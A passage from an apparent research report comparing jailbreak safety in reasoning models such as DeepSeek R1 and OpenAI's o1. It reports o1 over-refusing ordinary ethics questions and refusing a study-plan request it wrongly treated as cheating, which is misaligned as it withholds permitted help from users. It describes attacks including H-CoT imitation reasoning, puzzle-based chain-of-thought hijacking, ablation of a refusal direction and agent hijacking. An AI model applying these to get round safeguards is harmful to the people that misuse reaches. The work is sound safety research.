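In much of DeepSeek's other testing, R1 was only slightly less safe than V3, or no less safe. When the company translated its plain questions into 50 languages, V3 scored 75.3 per cent for safety and R1 scored 74.2, both without the filter. On the original questions, the two were almost equal on discrimination, but R1 gave unsafe answers to 32.5 per cent of the questions about harmful behaviour, compared with V3's 17.5 per cent, and to 28.9 per cent of those about illegal behaviour, compared with V3's 17.3. DeepSeek described R1's handling of illegal behaviour as exceptionally good,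 but this is true only with the filter on, which reduces the unsafe share to 6.6 per cent.

This comparison is much stronger evidence than Cisco's audit for Cisco's suspicion that R1's training had made it less safe. It nearly isolates the effect of reasoning training, but the two models' training also differed in other ways.

V3 also had some reasoning training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the company used a model from the R1 series to teach V3 habits such as checking its work. *DeepSeek* (2025), an overview of the company's models, adds that V3's fine-tuning set contained 1.5 million examples and that internal variants of R1 helped produce the reasoning examples. The comparison is therefore between R1, which had a lot of reasoning training, and V3, which had less.

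R1 also had its own safety training, although DeepSeek's release announcement did not mention any. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, some reused from V3's training. A last stage of reinforcement learning then included safety. According to the Nature supplement, this training used 12,000 questions about harmlessness, and a reward model trained on ranked answers scored R1's responses. By comparison, DeepSeek used about 80,000 prompts for mathematics, code, science and logic.

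In this account, R1 learned about safety from scores, whereas OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of the rules. R1's failure is therefore only weak evidence against deliberative alignment. It shows that a model can learn to reason at length, and receive some safety training, without learning to use its reasoning to resist jailbreaks. Part of the gap between R1 and V3 could also come from fine-tuning, if V3's contained more or better safety examples.

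Some of the gap between R1 and V3 may also come from judging R1's chain of thought along with its answer. On HarmBench, which DeepSeek tested separately, R1 without the filter had a safety score of 58.0 per cent with its chain of thought hidden and 35.0 per cent with it visible, while V3 scored 67.0 per cent. Most of R1's disadvantage on HarmBench thus came from the text of its reasoning. DeepSeek gave only one jailbreak figure for R1 and did not specify whether the judge was given the chain of thought. If it was, some of the 85.9 per cent could be cases where R1 reasoned about harmful details and then gave an acceptable answer. An attacker could still use those details, because R1 shows its reasoning, but such cases would make the comparison with V3 less fair.

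DeepSeek blamed R1's low HarmBench score on copyright requests, because R1 would write out song lyrics when asked. This would make the score less worrying, but it can't explain Cisco's result, since Cisco's sample probably contained no such requests.

### Low unsafe rates that come from refusing

o1 and the filtered version of R1 had two of the three lowest unsafe shares under jailbreak, and both achieved this mainly by refusing. Rejections made up $79.8/(79.8+8.1)=91$ per cent of the cases in which o1 avoided an unsafe answer. For R1 with its filter, the figure is also 91 per cent. For filtered V3, it is only 48 per cent, because V3 gave a safe answer to about half of the jailbreak prompts.

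When o1 did answer a jailbreak prompt, the answer was unsafe $12.1/(12.1+8.1)=60$ per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for V3 without its filter. The lower figure does not make V3 the safer model, since o1 refused four-fifths of the prompts and probably answered those on which the jailbreak worked best. o1's protection therefore came from refusing to answer, and its answers were often unsafe once an attacker got past that point. OpenAI had noticed something similar in its own tests with human attackers, where o1 gave more detail than GPT-4o after a successful jailbreak.

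Refusing is often the right response to a jailbreak, and OpenAI trained o1 to do it. The drawback is clearer on plain questions, half of which o1 rejected. It was unsafe on 9.0 per cent of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected only 3.6 per cent and was unsafe on 10.7 per cent, so it was nearly as safe as o1 and gave a useful answer about twice as often. Under attack, Claude's unsafe share rose to 26.2 per cent.

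### Does o1 also depend on a filter?

DeepSeek thought that o1's many rejections came from a strict filter around the model. It could test other companies' models only as complete services, so its figures for o1 combine the model's own refusals with any blocks by OpenAI. The fairer comparison for o1's 12.1 per cent is filtered R1's 4.3 per cent if DeepSeek is right, or unfiltered R1's 85.9 per cent if o1 did most of the refusing itself.

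OpenAI did run moderation models alongside o1, but said they were "for the most egregious content". In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) sent 1,260 unsafe prompts through OpenAI's API to a beta version of o3-mini, a model closely related to o1. OpenAI's system rejected 565 (44.8 per cent) with a policy message, apparently before they reached the model. The OpenAI models the team had tested earlier did not have this safeguard.

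Still, o3-mini seems to have handled many of the prompts safely without the safeguard's help. Only 15 of the 695 prompts that weren't blocked, about 2 per cent, led to an unsafe answer. The blocked prompts may have been the most dangerous, so o3-mini might have given unsafe answers more often without the safeguard. Arrieta and colleagues also tested R1, but used a 70-billion-parameter distilled version, which gave unsafe answers to 12 per cent of the prompts.

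In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Your prompt was flagged as potentially violating our usage policy*, users of o1-mini reported similar blocks. Several complained that OpenAI's system rejected prompts that GPT-4o accepted, including "hello". Some suspected that OpenAI was trying to protect the hidden chain of thought, and one pointed out that users could not tell whether a separate check or o1-mini's own reasoning had caused the error. These complaints are weak evidence of a filter against harmful content.

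Other evidence suggests that o1 itself did much of the refusing. It rejected 34.4 per cent of DeepSeek's plain ethics questions, on subjects such as marriage, family duties and conduct at work. A filter for the most egregious content should rarely block such questions. OpenAI also published a case in which o1 refused to help with a study plan for a university application because it wrongly concluded, in its chain of thought, that its rules forbade this as cheating. High rejection rates are not unique to reasoning models, since jailbreaks raised GPT-4o's rejection rate by 40.2 percentage points and o1's by 29.4.

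A filter probably blocked some of the prompts that DeepSeek sent to o1, but it is unlikely to account for most of the rejections on plain questions. For jailbreak prompts, it is unclear whether most rejections came from a filter or from o1 itself. DeepSeek put error messages from OpenAI's system in the same category as refusals that o1 wrote. Counting them separately would have reduced the uncertainty.

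### Limits of a developer's own test

The 85.9 per cent figure is more credible because it comes from DeepSeek, which had little reason to exaggerate R1's weakness. The filtered result needs more caution, because DeepSeek wrote the questions, the keyword list and the review standards. If the keywords cover the same subjects as the questions, the filter will look better in this test than in ordinary use. HarmBench provides a partial check, since outside researchers wrote its requests. The filter raised R1's HarmBench score from 35.0 to 89.3 per cent, so it also works on requests that DeepSeek did not write.

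DeepSeek built its jailbreak prompts by joining a template to a question, which also helped the filter because the question's own words remained and could match the keyword list. An attacker could encode the question or reword it to avoid the listed terms, and if nothing matched, V3 would never review the answer. DeepSeek reported no results for attacks designed to get around its filter.

*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, a researcher's account of writing a critique of the Nature paper, praises the safety evaluation as thorough but objects that it is "all static testing". DeepSeek fixed its templates in advance, whereas Cisco used a program to search for prompts. Even without a search, if 4.3 per cent of answers were unsafe, an attacker would have an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one unsafe answer in 50 attempts, assuming the attempts were independent.

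Under jailbreak, o1's unsafe share rose by only 3.1 points, which fits the weak form of OpenAI's claim. The result provides little support for the strong form because the test used 2,232 fixed templates, many of them probably already public, and OpenAI may have trained o1 to resist some of them. DeepSeek did not say where it got the templates.

An answer could also be labelled unsafe without helping anyone cause harm, because the judge checked whether answers met ethical standards, and the questions covered prejudice and family life as well as drugs and cybercrime. DeepSeek published no breakdown of the jailbreak results by subject, so R1's rate of unsafe answers to the most dangerous requests could be higher or lower than 85.9 per cent.

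DeepSeek recommended that anyone offering a service based on R1 add a similar filter. Someone who downloads the model to misuse it has no reason to add one, so the unfiltered figure is the relevant one in that case. Later DeepSeek models were also vulnerable to known jailbreaks. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on the later V4-Pro.

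## Models that reason about safety and still comply

DeepSeek's test measured how often R1 complied with jailbreaks, but not how its reasoning led it to comply. R1 displays its chain of thought, so outside researchers could look for where its reasoning failed. They found that R1 sometimes identified a request as dangerous in its reasoning and answered anyway. Other researchers designed attacks on the reasoning process, which succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against some models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

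### R1 and related models on the same tests

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared R1 with V3, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with R1-70B, a version of it that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Only one model in each pair reasons at length, so the differences show roughly what reasoning training changed. OpenAI's o3-mini was the only closed model in the study.

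Four of the tests used harmful requests without a collection of jailbreaks. The largest, AIR-Bench, has 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. The other three consisted of requests for help with cyberattacks, attempts to misuse a tool for running code, and a phishing conversation that the model conducted with a simulated victim. The researchers took their jailbreaks from a collection called WildGuard.

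| Model | AIR-Bench: safe | Cyberattacks: safe | Code tool: safe | Phishing: safe | Jailbreaks: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.9% | 27.1% | 70.4% | 4.0% | 82.1% |
| R1-70B | 46.0% | 22.3% | 43.2% | 0.0% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.8% | 14.6% | 82.2% | 0.0% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.6% | 7.4% | 49.6% | 0.0% | 73.9% |
| o3-mini | 70.1% | 80.9% | 95.4% | 95.0% | 56.6% |

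Reasoning training had no consistent effect on safety. R1-70B was less safe than Llama 3.3 on all four sets of harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues suggested that training on R1's outputs had undone some of Llama's safety training. R1 was less safe than V3 on the cyberattack and code tests but 12.8 points safer on AIR-Bench. Under jailbreak attacks, R1-70B did somewhat better than Llama 3.3, and R1 did somewhat better than V3.

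The jailbreak result conflicts with DeepSeek's own test, in which R1 gave unsafe answers more than twice as often as V3. The two tests used different prompts and different standards for an unsafe answer. WildGuard's jailbreaks also worked far better on V3 than DeepSeek's templates did. Whether R1 looks safer than V3 therefore seems to depend on which jailbreaks the tester chooses.

o3-mini was the safest model on every test, and it still fully answered 92.8 per cent of the harmless questions in XSTest, compared with R1's 96.0 per cent. But jailbreaks worked on it more than half the time. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that they could not see all of its safety mechanisms, so its own reasoning may not deserve all the credit for the refusals.

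### How safety reasoning fails

A model without a chain of thought usually refuses at once if it refuses at all. In R1, Zhou and colleagues found, the chain of thought usually settles the matter. If R1 considers safety there and decides that it should not help, it refuses. If the question never comes up, or R1 concludes that the request is acceptable, it answers. Under jailbreak, they saw this process fail in three ways:

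- R1 notes that the request may be harmful but goes on working out how to satisfy the user.
- R1 considers the danger, but the jailbreak's disguise misleads it into accepting the request.
- R1 never considers safety and starts on the task straight away.

More deliberation might expose a misleading disguise, but it does little when the model's reasoning never addresses safety. When the reasoning has already identified a danger, the model needs to act on that conclusion, and longer reasoning may just give it more opportunity to justify complying. OpenAI's deliberative alignment should strengthen the link between identifying a danger and refusing, so o1 may not share R1's weakness. Zhou and colleagues gave examples of the three patterns but did not count them, so it is unclear which is most common.

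They did measure how often the reasoning was unsafe, by giving the chain of thought and the final answer to the same judge.

| Share judged safe | R1: answer | R1: reasoning | R1-70B: answer | R1-70B: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 51.6% | 48.5% | 46.0% | 40.4% |
| Cyberattacks | 7.4% | 4.8% | 22.3% | 20.2% |
| Code tool | 49.6% | 38.9% | 43.2% | 35.0% |
| WildGuard jailbreaks | 33.2% | 18.9% | 28.7% | 15.3% |

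The gap is widest under jailbreak. There, 33.2 per cent of R1's answers were safe, but only 18.9 per cent of its chains of thought were. At least $(33.2-18.9)/33.2=43$ per cent of the safe answers must therefore have followed unsafe reasoning. (The safe shares for WildGuard are a few points higher here than the attack success rates in the paper's jailbreak test imply, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

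Some of these cases are worse than others. In one, R1 listed ways to break into an organisation's network, then noted that this was illegal and refused, but anyone reading the chain of thought already had the list. In another, R1 identified the problem early and looked for a legitimate version of the request, mentioning only general information.

### Do better reasoners do more harm when they fail?

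Zhou and colleagues also assessed how helpful the unsafe answers were. For AIR-Bench, they used two reward models, which predict how helpful people would find a response, to score answers to the questions that both models in a pair had answered unsafely. The reasoning models scored higher. In the phishing test, Llama 3.3 graded the attackers' persuasion, rapport and argument on a scale from 0 to 5. R1 averaged 2.89 and V3 2.17, while R1-70B averaged 1.96 and Llama itself 1.61.

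Reward models are a weak test of harm because they can give higher scores to long, well-organised answers and do not measure whether dangerous instructions would work. The phishing scores avoid part of this problem because they measure the model's conduct in a conversation, although the victim was another language model.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) provides better evidence because it uses questions with known answers. It measured how much accuracy models lost on five benchmarks under 28 jailbreaks, and found that more capable models generally lost less. On four of the benchmarks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 lost between 0 and 6 per cent of its normal accuracy with extended thinking, and between 4 and 17 per cent without it. On the fifth, it lost more with extended thinking (25 per cent) than without it (17 per cent).

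Souly and colleagues found that models lost capability after jailbreaks, but this loss seems to be disappearing in strong reasoning models. This is compatible with OpenAI's claim that deliberation makes jailbreaks less likely to succeed, because the loss concerns what happens after one succeeds. A developer has to weigh both effects, since halving the number of successful attacks is worth less if each success gives the attacker much better help.

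### H-CoT and imitated reasoning

An attacker who has seen how a model reasons can imitate that reasoning. *H-CoT* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, February 2025) presents an attack that adds imitation reasoning to a harmful request, so that the model carries on with the task instead of judging whether to do it. The researchers tested the attack on their Malicious-Educator set, which contains 50 requests for criminal methods that claim an educational purpose. The requests cover ten categories, including terrorism, human trafficking, cybercrime and self-harm.

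The success rates below are shares of attempts. The researchers made ten attempts per request on o1 and o3-mini, and five on the other models. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 5, and every failed attempt scores 0.

| Model | Success without H-CoT | Success with H-CoT | Mean harmfulness with H-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.8% | 94.6% | 4.30 |
| o1-pro | 1.2% | 97.6% | 4.57 |
| o3-mini | 8.4% | 98.0% | 4.51 |
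| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.2% | 96.8% | 4.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 91.6% | 100.0% | 4.71 |

Kuo and colleagues reported that the attack cut o1's refusal rate from 98 per cent to below 2 per cent. This is compatible with the 5.4 per cent of attempts that failed, because an attempt could fail without the model refusing, for example if it offered comfort or advice on preventing crime.

Kuo and colleagues included only requests that o1 had refused, so o1's low compliance rate without H-CoT was partly a result of their selection. The gap between o1 and R1 would probably be smaller on a neutral set. But the selection can't explain why o1 answered nearly all the same requests once the researchers added imitation reasoning. R1 and Gemini complied with most of the requests even without it, so the attack is most informative about OpenAI's models.

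Two older attacks did much worse than H-CoT on o1. Hiding the request in fiction succeeded 1.0 per cent of the time, and using a cipher succeeded 32.0 per cent of the time. The cipher's successes were also mild. Failures count as 0, so dividing the mean harmfulness score by the success rate gives the average severity of a successful answer, which is $0.50/0.320\approx1.6$ for the cipher and $4.30/0.946\approx4.5$ for H-CoT. In January 2025, o1 therefore resisted some jailbreaks, and imitating its reasoning was much more effective than disguising the request.

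H-CoT is semi-universal by the definitions used here, although Kuo and colleagues called it universal, because they prepared the imitation reasoning for o1 by hand for each request. The attack transferred to a pre-release version of o3-mini from December 2024. That version did not display its chain of thought, so they used imitations of o1's reasoning, which worked on 98 per cent of attempts.

They also retested o1 in February and found that it had become less safe. They suspected that competition from R1 had led OpenAI to sacrifice safety for usefulness, but their only evidence was the timing. o1's behaviour also varied with the apparent location of the user's internet connection. OpenAI may have been running several versions or settings at once, which would make the January results hard to reproduce.

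In their experience with R1, DeepSeek's service often displayed a harmful answer and then replaced it with a refusal, so an attacker could save the text before it disappeared. If DeepSeek counted such exchanges as rejections in its own test, its figure of 4.3 per cent unsafe answers with the filter on understates what an attentive attacker could obtain.

### Chain-of-Thought Hijacking and long harmless reasoning

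In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe a different attack with a similar name. It has a model reason at length about a harmless puzzle before dealing with a harmful request. They tested it on 100 HarmBench requests and ran three earlier attacks on reasoning models for comparison.

| Model | Mousetrap | H-CoT | AutoRAN | Chain-of-Thought Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
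| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44% | 60% | 69% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 65% | 47% | 94% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 60% | 66% | 61% | 100% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 22% | 11% | 5% | 94% |

The new attack also succeeded on every request to R1 and three other Chinese reasoning models. These rates depend on an automated attacker that revised its prompts based on the target's answers, and on an automated judge. Zhao and colleagues also ran the older attacks themselves, and had less reason to make them work well than their inventors did. But these factors probably don't explain a gap as large as the one on Claude 4 Sonnet, where the older attacks succeeded at most 22 per cent of the time and the new one succeeded 94 per cent of the time.

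Zhao and colleagues thought the attack worked because long reasoning weakens refusal. In a pilot study, they gave 100 harmful requests to s1-32B, an open-weight model. It complied with 27 per cent when they cut its reasoning short, 51 per cent when they left the reasoning alone, and 80 per cent when they asked for more. They wrote that their findings "directly challenge" the assumption that longer reasoning improves robustness.

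Zhao and colleagues' test of GPT-5-mini makes it less clear that long reasoning is the main cause. They ran the attack on 50 requests at three levels of reasoning effort, and it succeeded on 36 at the minimal level, 38 at the low level and 34 at the high level. Chance could easily produce such small differences. If long reasoning were the main cause, the attack should have worked much less well at minimal effort. The puzzle may also help by disguising the request, as many ordinary jailbreaks do. Zhao and colleagues replied that the effort setting may not directly control the length of the chain of thought, but they didn't report the lengths alongside these results.

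The puzzle attack conflicts less with the results of Zaremba and colleagues than it seems to. In OpenAI's experiments, most of the extra computation went to a task with a clear rule about what to ignore, whereas in the puzzle attack it goes to the puzzle. The weak form of OpenAI's claim is that an attack's success is a function of the total computation $c$, but presumably only the part the model uses to decide whether to comply protects it. An attacker who can fill the chain of thought with other work can increase $c$ without increasing that part. Zaremba and colleagues had seen a similar pattern, in which unusually long reasoning was associated with more successful attacks.

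### The refusal signal inside the model

To find out what long reasoning does, Zhao and colleagues looked inside Qwen3-14B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers averaged the activations for harmful instructions and for harmless ones, then took the difference between the averages. This difference, scaled to length 1, is the refusal direction $v$. For an activation $h$, the strength of the refusal signal is

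$$\mathcal{R}=\langle h,v\rangle,$$

the amount of $h$ that points in the direction $v$.

They changed this signal to check that it affects behaviour. When they removed the refusal direction from the activations, the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-14B answered rose from 11 to 91 per cent. When they added it on harmless requests, the share answered fell from 94 to 1 per cent. The experiment also shows that someone who controls an open-weight model can switch off most of its refusals without a jailbreak.

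Zhao and colleagues next placed the same puzzle before every request and cut the model's reasoning about the puzzle to six lengths. As the reasoning grew longer, the refusal signal weakened for harmful requests, mainly in the later layers, but hardly changed for harmless ones. They called this effect refusal dilution and found a similar pattern in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

They then looked for a cause in the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much each earlier piece of text influences the next one. For each head, they compared the attention on the harmful request $H$ with the attention on the puzzle prompt $P$:

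$$\text{attention ratio}=\frac{\sum_{t\in H}\alpha_t}{\sum_{t\in P}\alpha_t}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the weight that the head gives to a piece of text $t$. The ratio fell as the reasoning grew. The prompt was the same at every reasoning length, so the fall had to come from the added reasoning. Disabling the heads with the clearest decline weakened the refusal signal more than disabling the same number of random heads.

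This is good evidence that long harmless reasoning can weaken a model's refusal signal, but weaker evidence about why Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 4 Sonnet complied, since only their developers can examine their activations. A model with a weakened signal might also still refuse if enough of the signal remains.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) describe a different failure in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse. In several poorly protected reasoning models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high through most of the chain of thought, then dropped sharply just before the answer. This "refusal cliff" resembles the cases in which R1 recognised the danger and complied anyway. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop.

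Both accounts may be right, because they describe different situations. Yin and colleagues tracked reasoning about the harmful request itself, whereas Zhao and colleagues filled the chain of thought with a puzzle. Yin and colleagues also found that a few attention heads caused much of the drop. Disabling 3 per cent of the heads cut the attack success rate to below 10 per cent, which suggests that these models had learned to detect danger but not to act on it reliably.

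A model's chain of thought can also help it keep refusing. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tried to turn refusals into compliance by altering the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. They succeeded in 39 per cent of cases when they kept the original chain of thought and in 70 per cent when they removed it. The rate rose to 94 per cent when they let the model write new reasoning while they altered its activations. After they stopped altering the activations, the new reasoning alone preserved 48 per cent of this effect, so the text itself was contributing to compliance.

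### Deliberation as an input

These results have a simple explanation in how a reasoning model produces an answer. Given a request $x$, the model first writes a chain of thought $z$ and then an answer $y$ that depends on both:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

OpenAI hoped that $z$ would work like a judge's deliberation about the request. But the model also reads $z$ as text, much as it reads the request. An attacker who writes $x$ can influence which $z$ the model produces, and one who runs an open-weight model or uses certain commercial services can write part of $z$ directly.

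In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly models follow reasoning that is not their own. They gave each model the first 200 words of another model's chain of thought and had it continue. The unsafe openings came from the least safe of five models distilled from R1, and the safer openings came from the safest, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version. The table shows the share of safe answers to StrongREJECT requests.

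| Model | Own reasoning | Unsafe opening | Safer opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 35.9% | 20.8% | 63.6% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 57.8% | 45.1% | 71.2% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 67.8% | 47.6% | 69.3% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 72.2% | 35.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 95.2% | 76.7% | 84.4% |

Every model became less safe after an unsafe opening, and the largest model's safety fell the most. Openings from the 32-billion-parameter model made the weaker models safer but Qwen3-4B less safe, because its own reasoning had been better. These models are small and some had little safety training, but the pattern is what one would expect if a model continues from its chain of thought without checking it.

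*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found that small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning could fully determine whether a distilled model refused. *First Token Matters* (2026) traced safety failures to the agreeable word, such as "Okay", that many reasoning models begin with. But it also found that the model's last layers favoured such words whether or not the final answer was harmful, so an agreeable first word can't by itself explain why a model complies.

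### Would hiding the chain of thought help?

Kuo and colleagues advised developers not to display reasoning about safety, because it shows attackers what to imitate. They praised OpenAI for starting to hide o3-mini's reasoning on some dangerous requests. Hiding it also keeps users from reading harmful details that the model considers before refusing.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models while forcing the chain of thought to lengths between 100 and 16,000 tokens (words or word fragments). When they judged only the final answers, longer reasoning made little difference on harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70 per cent of them at every length. When they judged the chain of thought instead, robustness to harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 per cent as the reasoning grew longer.

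Part of the reason is arithmetic. If each token has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something harmful, whatever came before it, the chance that a chain of $L$ tokens reveals something is at least

$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

With $p=0.0001$, this is about 10 per cent for 1,000 tokens and 63 per cent for 10,000. A fixed $p$ is unrealistic, since a model that has decided to refuse is unlikely to write instructions afterwards. But the calculation shows why a displayed chain of thought can become less safe as it gets longer, even if the final answer does not.

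Hiding the reasoning is an incomplete defence. H-CoT worked on o3-mini without using that model's displayed reasoning, because imitations of o1's were close enough. The puzzle attack needs the model to reason for a long time, but the attacker does not have to read the reasoning. Hidden reasoning can also leak. In a Gray Swan competition that Wu and colleagues describe, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to output their chains of thought at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. This rate is low, but an attacker needs only a few examples to imitate.

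Hiding a model's reasoning also makes its failures harder for outsiders to study. Zhou and colleagues could identify R1's failures only because DeepSeek displayed its reasoning, and nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for o1. A developer could hide the reasoning from ordinary users while letting a monitor and selected researchers read it. This would keep most of the benefit for safety research, but the public would have to depend on whoever the developer chose to give access.

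### Training and checks during reasoning

Developers can also train models to recover from bad reasoning. Peng and colleagues did this by starting some training examples with an unsafe chain of thought and rewarding the model only if it still reached a safe answer. They compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data, using a distilled Llama 8B model. After an unsafe opening, the original model gave safe answers 45 per cent of the time, the ordinarily trained model 79 per cent, and the model trained to recover 99 per cent. The model trained to recover also answered 92 per cent of the harmless questions on XSTest, compared with 78 per cent for the ordinarily trained model, so it did not become safer by refusing everything.

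The gains extended to jailbreaks not used in training. Peng and colleagues tried requests disguised as code, requests rewritten inside harmless scenarios, and prompts optimised with access to the model's weights. The model trained to recover from flawed reasoning stayed safe against 79 to 88 per cent of these, compared with 52 to 71 per cent for the ordinarily trained one. This is some of the better evidence that training a model's reasoning can protect it against attacks that developers did not anticipate. It falls short of the strong form of OpenAI's claim, since 12 to 21 per cent of the attacks still worked. *AdvChain* (2025) also trained models on flawed reasoning followed by a correction, after finding that small early errors tend to grow over later steps.

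Developers could also run checks while the model is reasoning. Zhao and colleagues suggested monitoring the refusal signal across layers or forcing the model to keep attending to the harmful part of a request. Kuo and colleagues proposed separating the core request from any reasoning supplied with it and judging the request alone. That would address H-CoT directly, but it may be harder to apply to the puzzle attack, in which the harmful request is part of the puzzle.

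FAR.AI's researchers still think that higher reasoning levels generally make models harder to jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the full account of the group's jailbreak ranking, gives two reasons: the model has more room to notice that someone is manipulating it, and a monitor has more reasoning to inspect before the answer appears. The group therefore screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning level and planned to retest any promising jailbreak at a high one.

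### Retests on later models

In *Reasoning as an Attack Surface*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran H-CoT again on 50 harmful requests from another benchmark. It succeeded on 92 per cent of them against R1 and 86 per cent against o3-mini, but only 36 per cent against GPT-5. For GPT-5, OpenAI had changed both its safety training and the safeguards around the model, so the improvement may not have come from better reasoning about safety. Newer models were not always more resistant, since H-CoT succeeded less often against the older o1-mini (54 per cent) than against R1 or o3-mini.

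Li and colleagues also developed an attack that searches for effective imitation reasoning. It succeeded on 54 per cent of requests to GPT-5, compared with 36 per cent for H-CoT. With only 50 requests, the difference could partly be chance, but it fits the "whack-a-mole" pattern that Zaremba and colleagues described.

GPT-5 is no longer a current model, and there appears to be no published retest of either H-CoT or Chain-of-Thought Hijacking on the leading models of late 2026. The success rates of 94 to 100 per cent that Zhao and colleagues found are therefore results for models from 2025. Zhao and colleagues reported their attack to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI before publishing it, and several of the companies began evaluating defences.

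## Tests of later open-weight reasoning models

DeepSeek's models were still easy to jailbreak more than a year after R1's release. In September 2025, the US government reported that an updated R1 had complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests under a common jailbreak. In May 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro complied with every request under a public jailbreak. Other open-weight reasoning models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, resisted known jailbreaks much better. These results mainly apply to people who use the models as released, because anyone with the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing.

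### The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation comparing DeepSeek's R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1 with the US models GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS and Claude Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. Under a common jailbreaking technique, it responded to 94 per cent of "overtly malicious requests", compared with 8 per cent for the US models.

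The requests concerned hacking and online fraud. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an opinion article that favours restrictions on Chinese models, gives hijacking webcams and running romance-investment scams as examples. It says one DeepSeek model complied with every request but doesn't mention a jailbreak, so a reader could think the model complied without one. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, links the high compliance rates to public jailbreak prompts. The article gives ranges of 95 to 100 per cent for DeepSeek and 5 to 12 per cent for the US models, but doesn't explain whether the ranges cover different models or different kinds of request.

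Cisco's 100 per cent success rate against the original R1 came from a program that kept searching for a prompt that worked. CAISI reached 94 per cent on R1-0528 with a technique that was already common. A single technique that works that often is close to a universal jailbreak for the subjects tested. But NIST's announcement does not give the number of requests or the standard for counting a response as successful, so the figure may include answers that would be of little use to a criminal.

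The announcement also does not make clear whether GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 ran behind their developers' filters. OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the weights of either model, so Ticong can't be right that CAISI tested all the models on locally run weights. If the filters were on, they may explain part of the gap between 94 and 8 per cent.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the leading US models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user is the victim rather than the attacker. But both kinds of attack can exploit a model's failure to tell genuine instructions from other text. Zaremba and colleagues listed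 the ability to make this distinction as their first condition for a safe response.

### GPT-OSS as a fairer comparison

GPT-OSS is the best of the four US models to compare with R1-0528 because it also reasons at length and has public weights. OpenAI trained it with deliberative alignment (*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, 2026) and with an instruction hierarchy that ranks the system's instructions above the user's. OpenAI found that both sizes of the model did about as well as o4-mini on StrongREJECT's known jailbreaks (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

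NIST's announcement does not give a separate jailbreak rate for GPT-OSS, but the average limits how high it could be. Suppose that the 8 per cent is a simple average over all four US models, and that the other three never complied. The rate $g$ for GPT-OSS would then be

$$\frac{g+0+0+0}{4}=8\%\quad\Rightarrow\quad g=32\%.$$

Even in this extreme case, GPT-OSS would have complied about a third as often as R1-0528. If Ticong's range of 5 to 12 per cent covers the individual models, GPT-OSS complied at most 12 per cent of the time. An open-weight reasoning model can therefore resist a common jailbreak far better than R1-0528 did.

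R1-0528 was the stronger reasoner of the two, at least on difficult science questions. It scored 81.3 per cent on GPQA, against 71.2 for GPT-OSS, in a table that CAISI published in December 2025. This fits the weak relationship between GPQA scores and robustness that AISI had found. OpenAI's safety training is a more likely explanation than reasoning ability for GPT-OSS's greater robustness, but the two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of deliberative alignment.

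*Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025) cites several jailbreaks of GPT-OSS that people had posted on X, Reddit and LessWrong by late September 2025. OpenAI had found the model generally worse than o4-mini at following the instruction hierarchy. It warned in the model card that developers might therefore be less able to prevent jailbreaks by adding protective instructions to the system message.

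### The politics of the release

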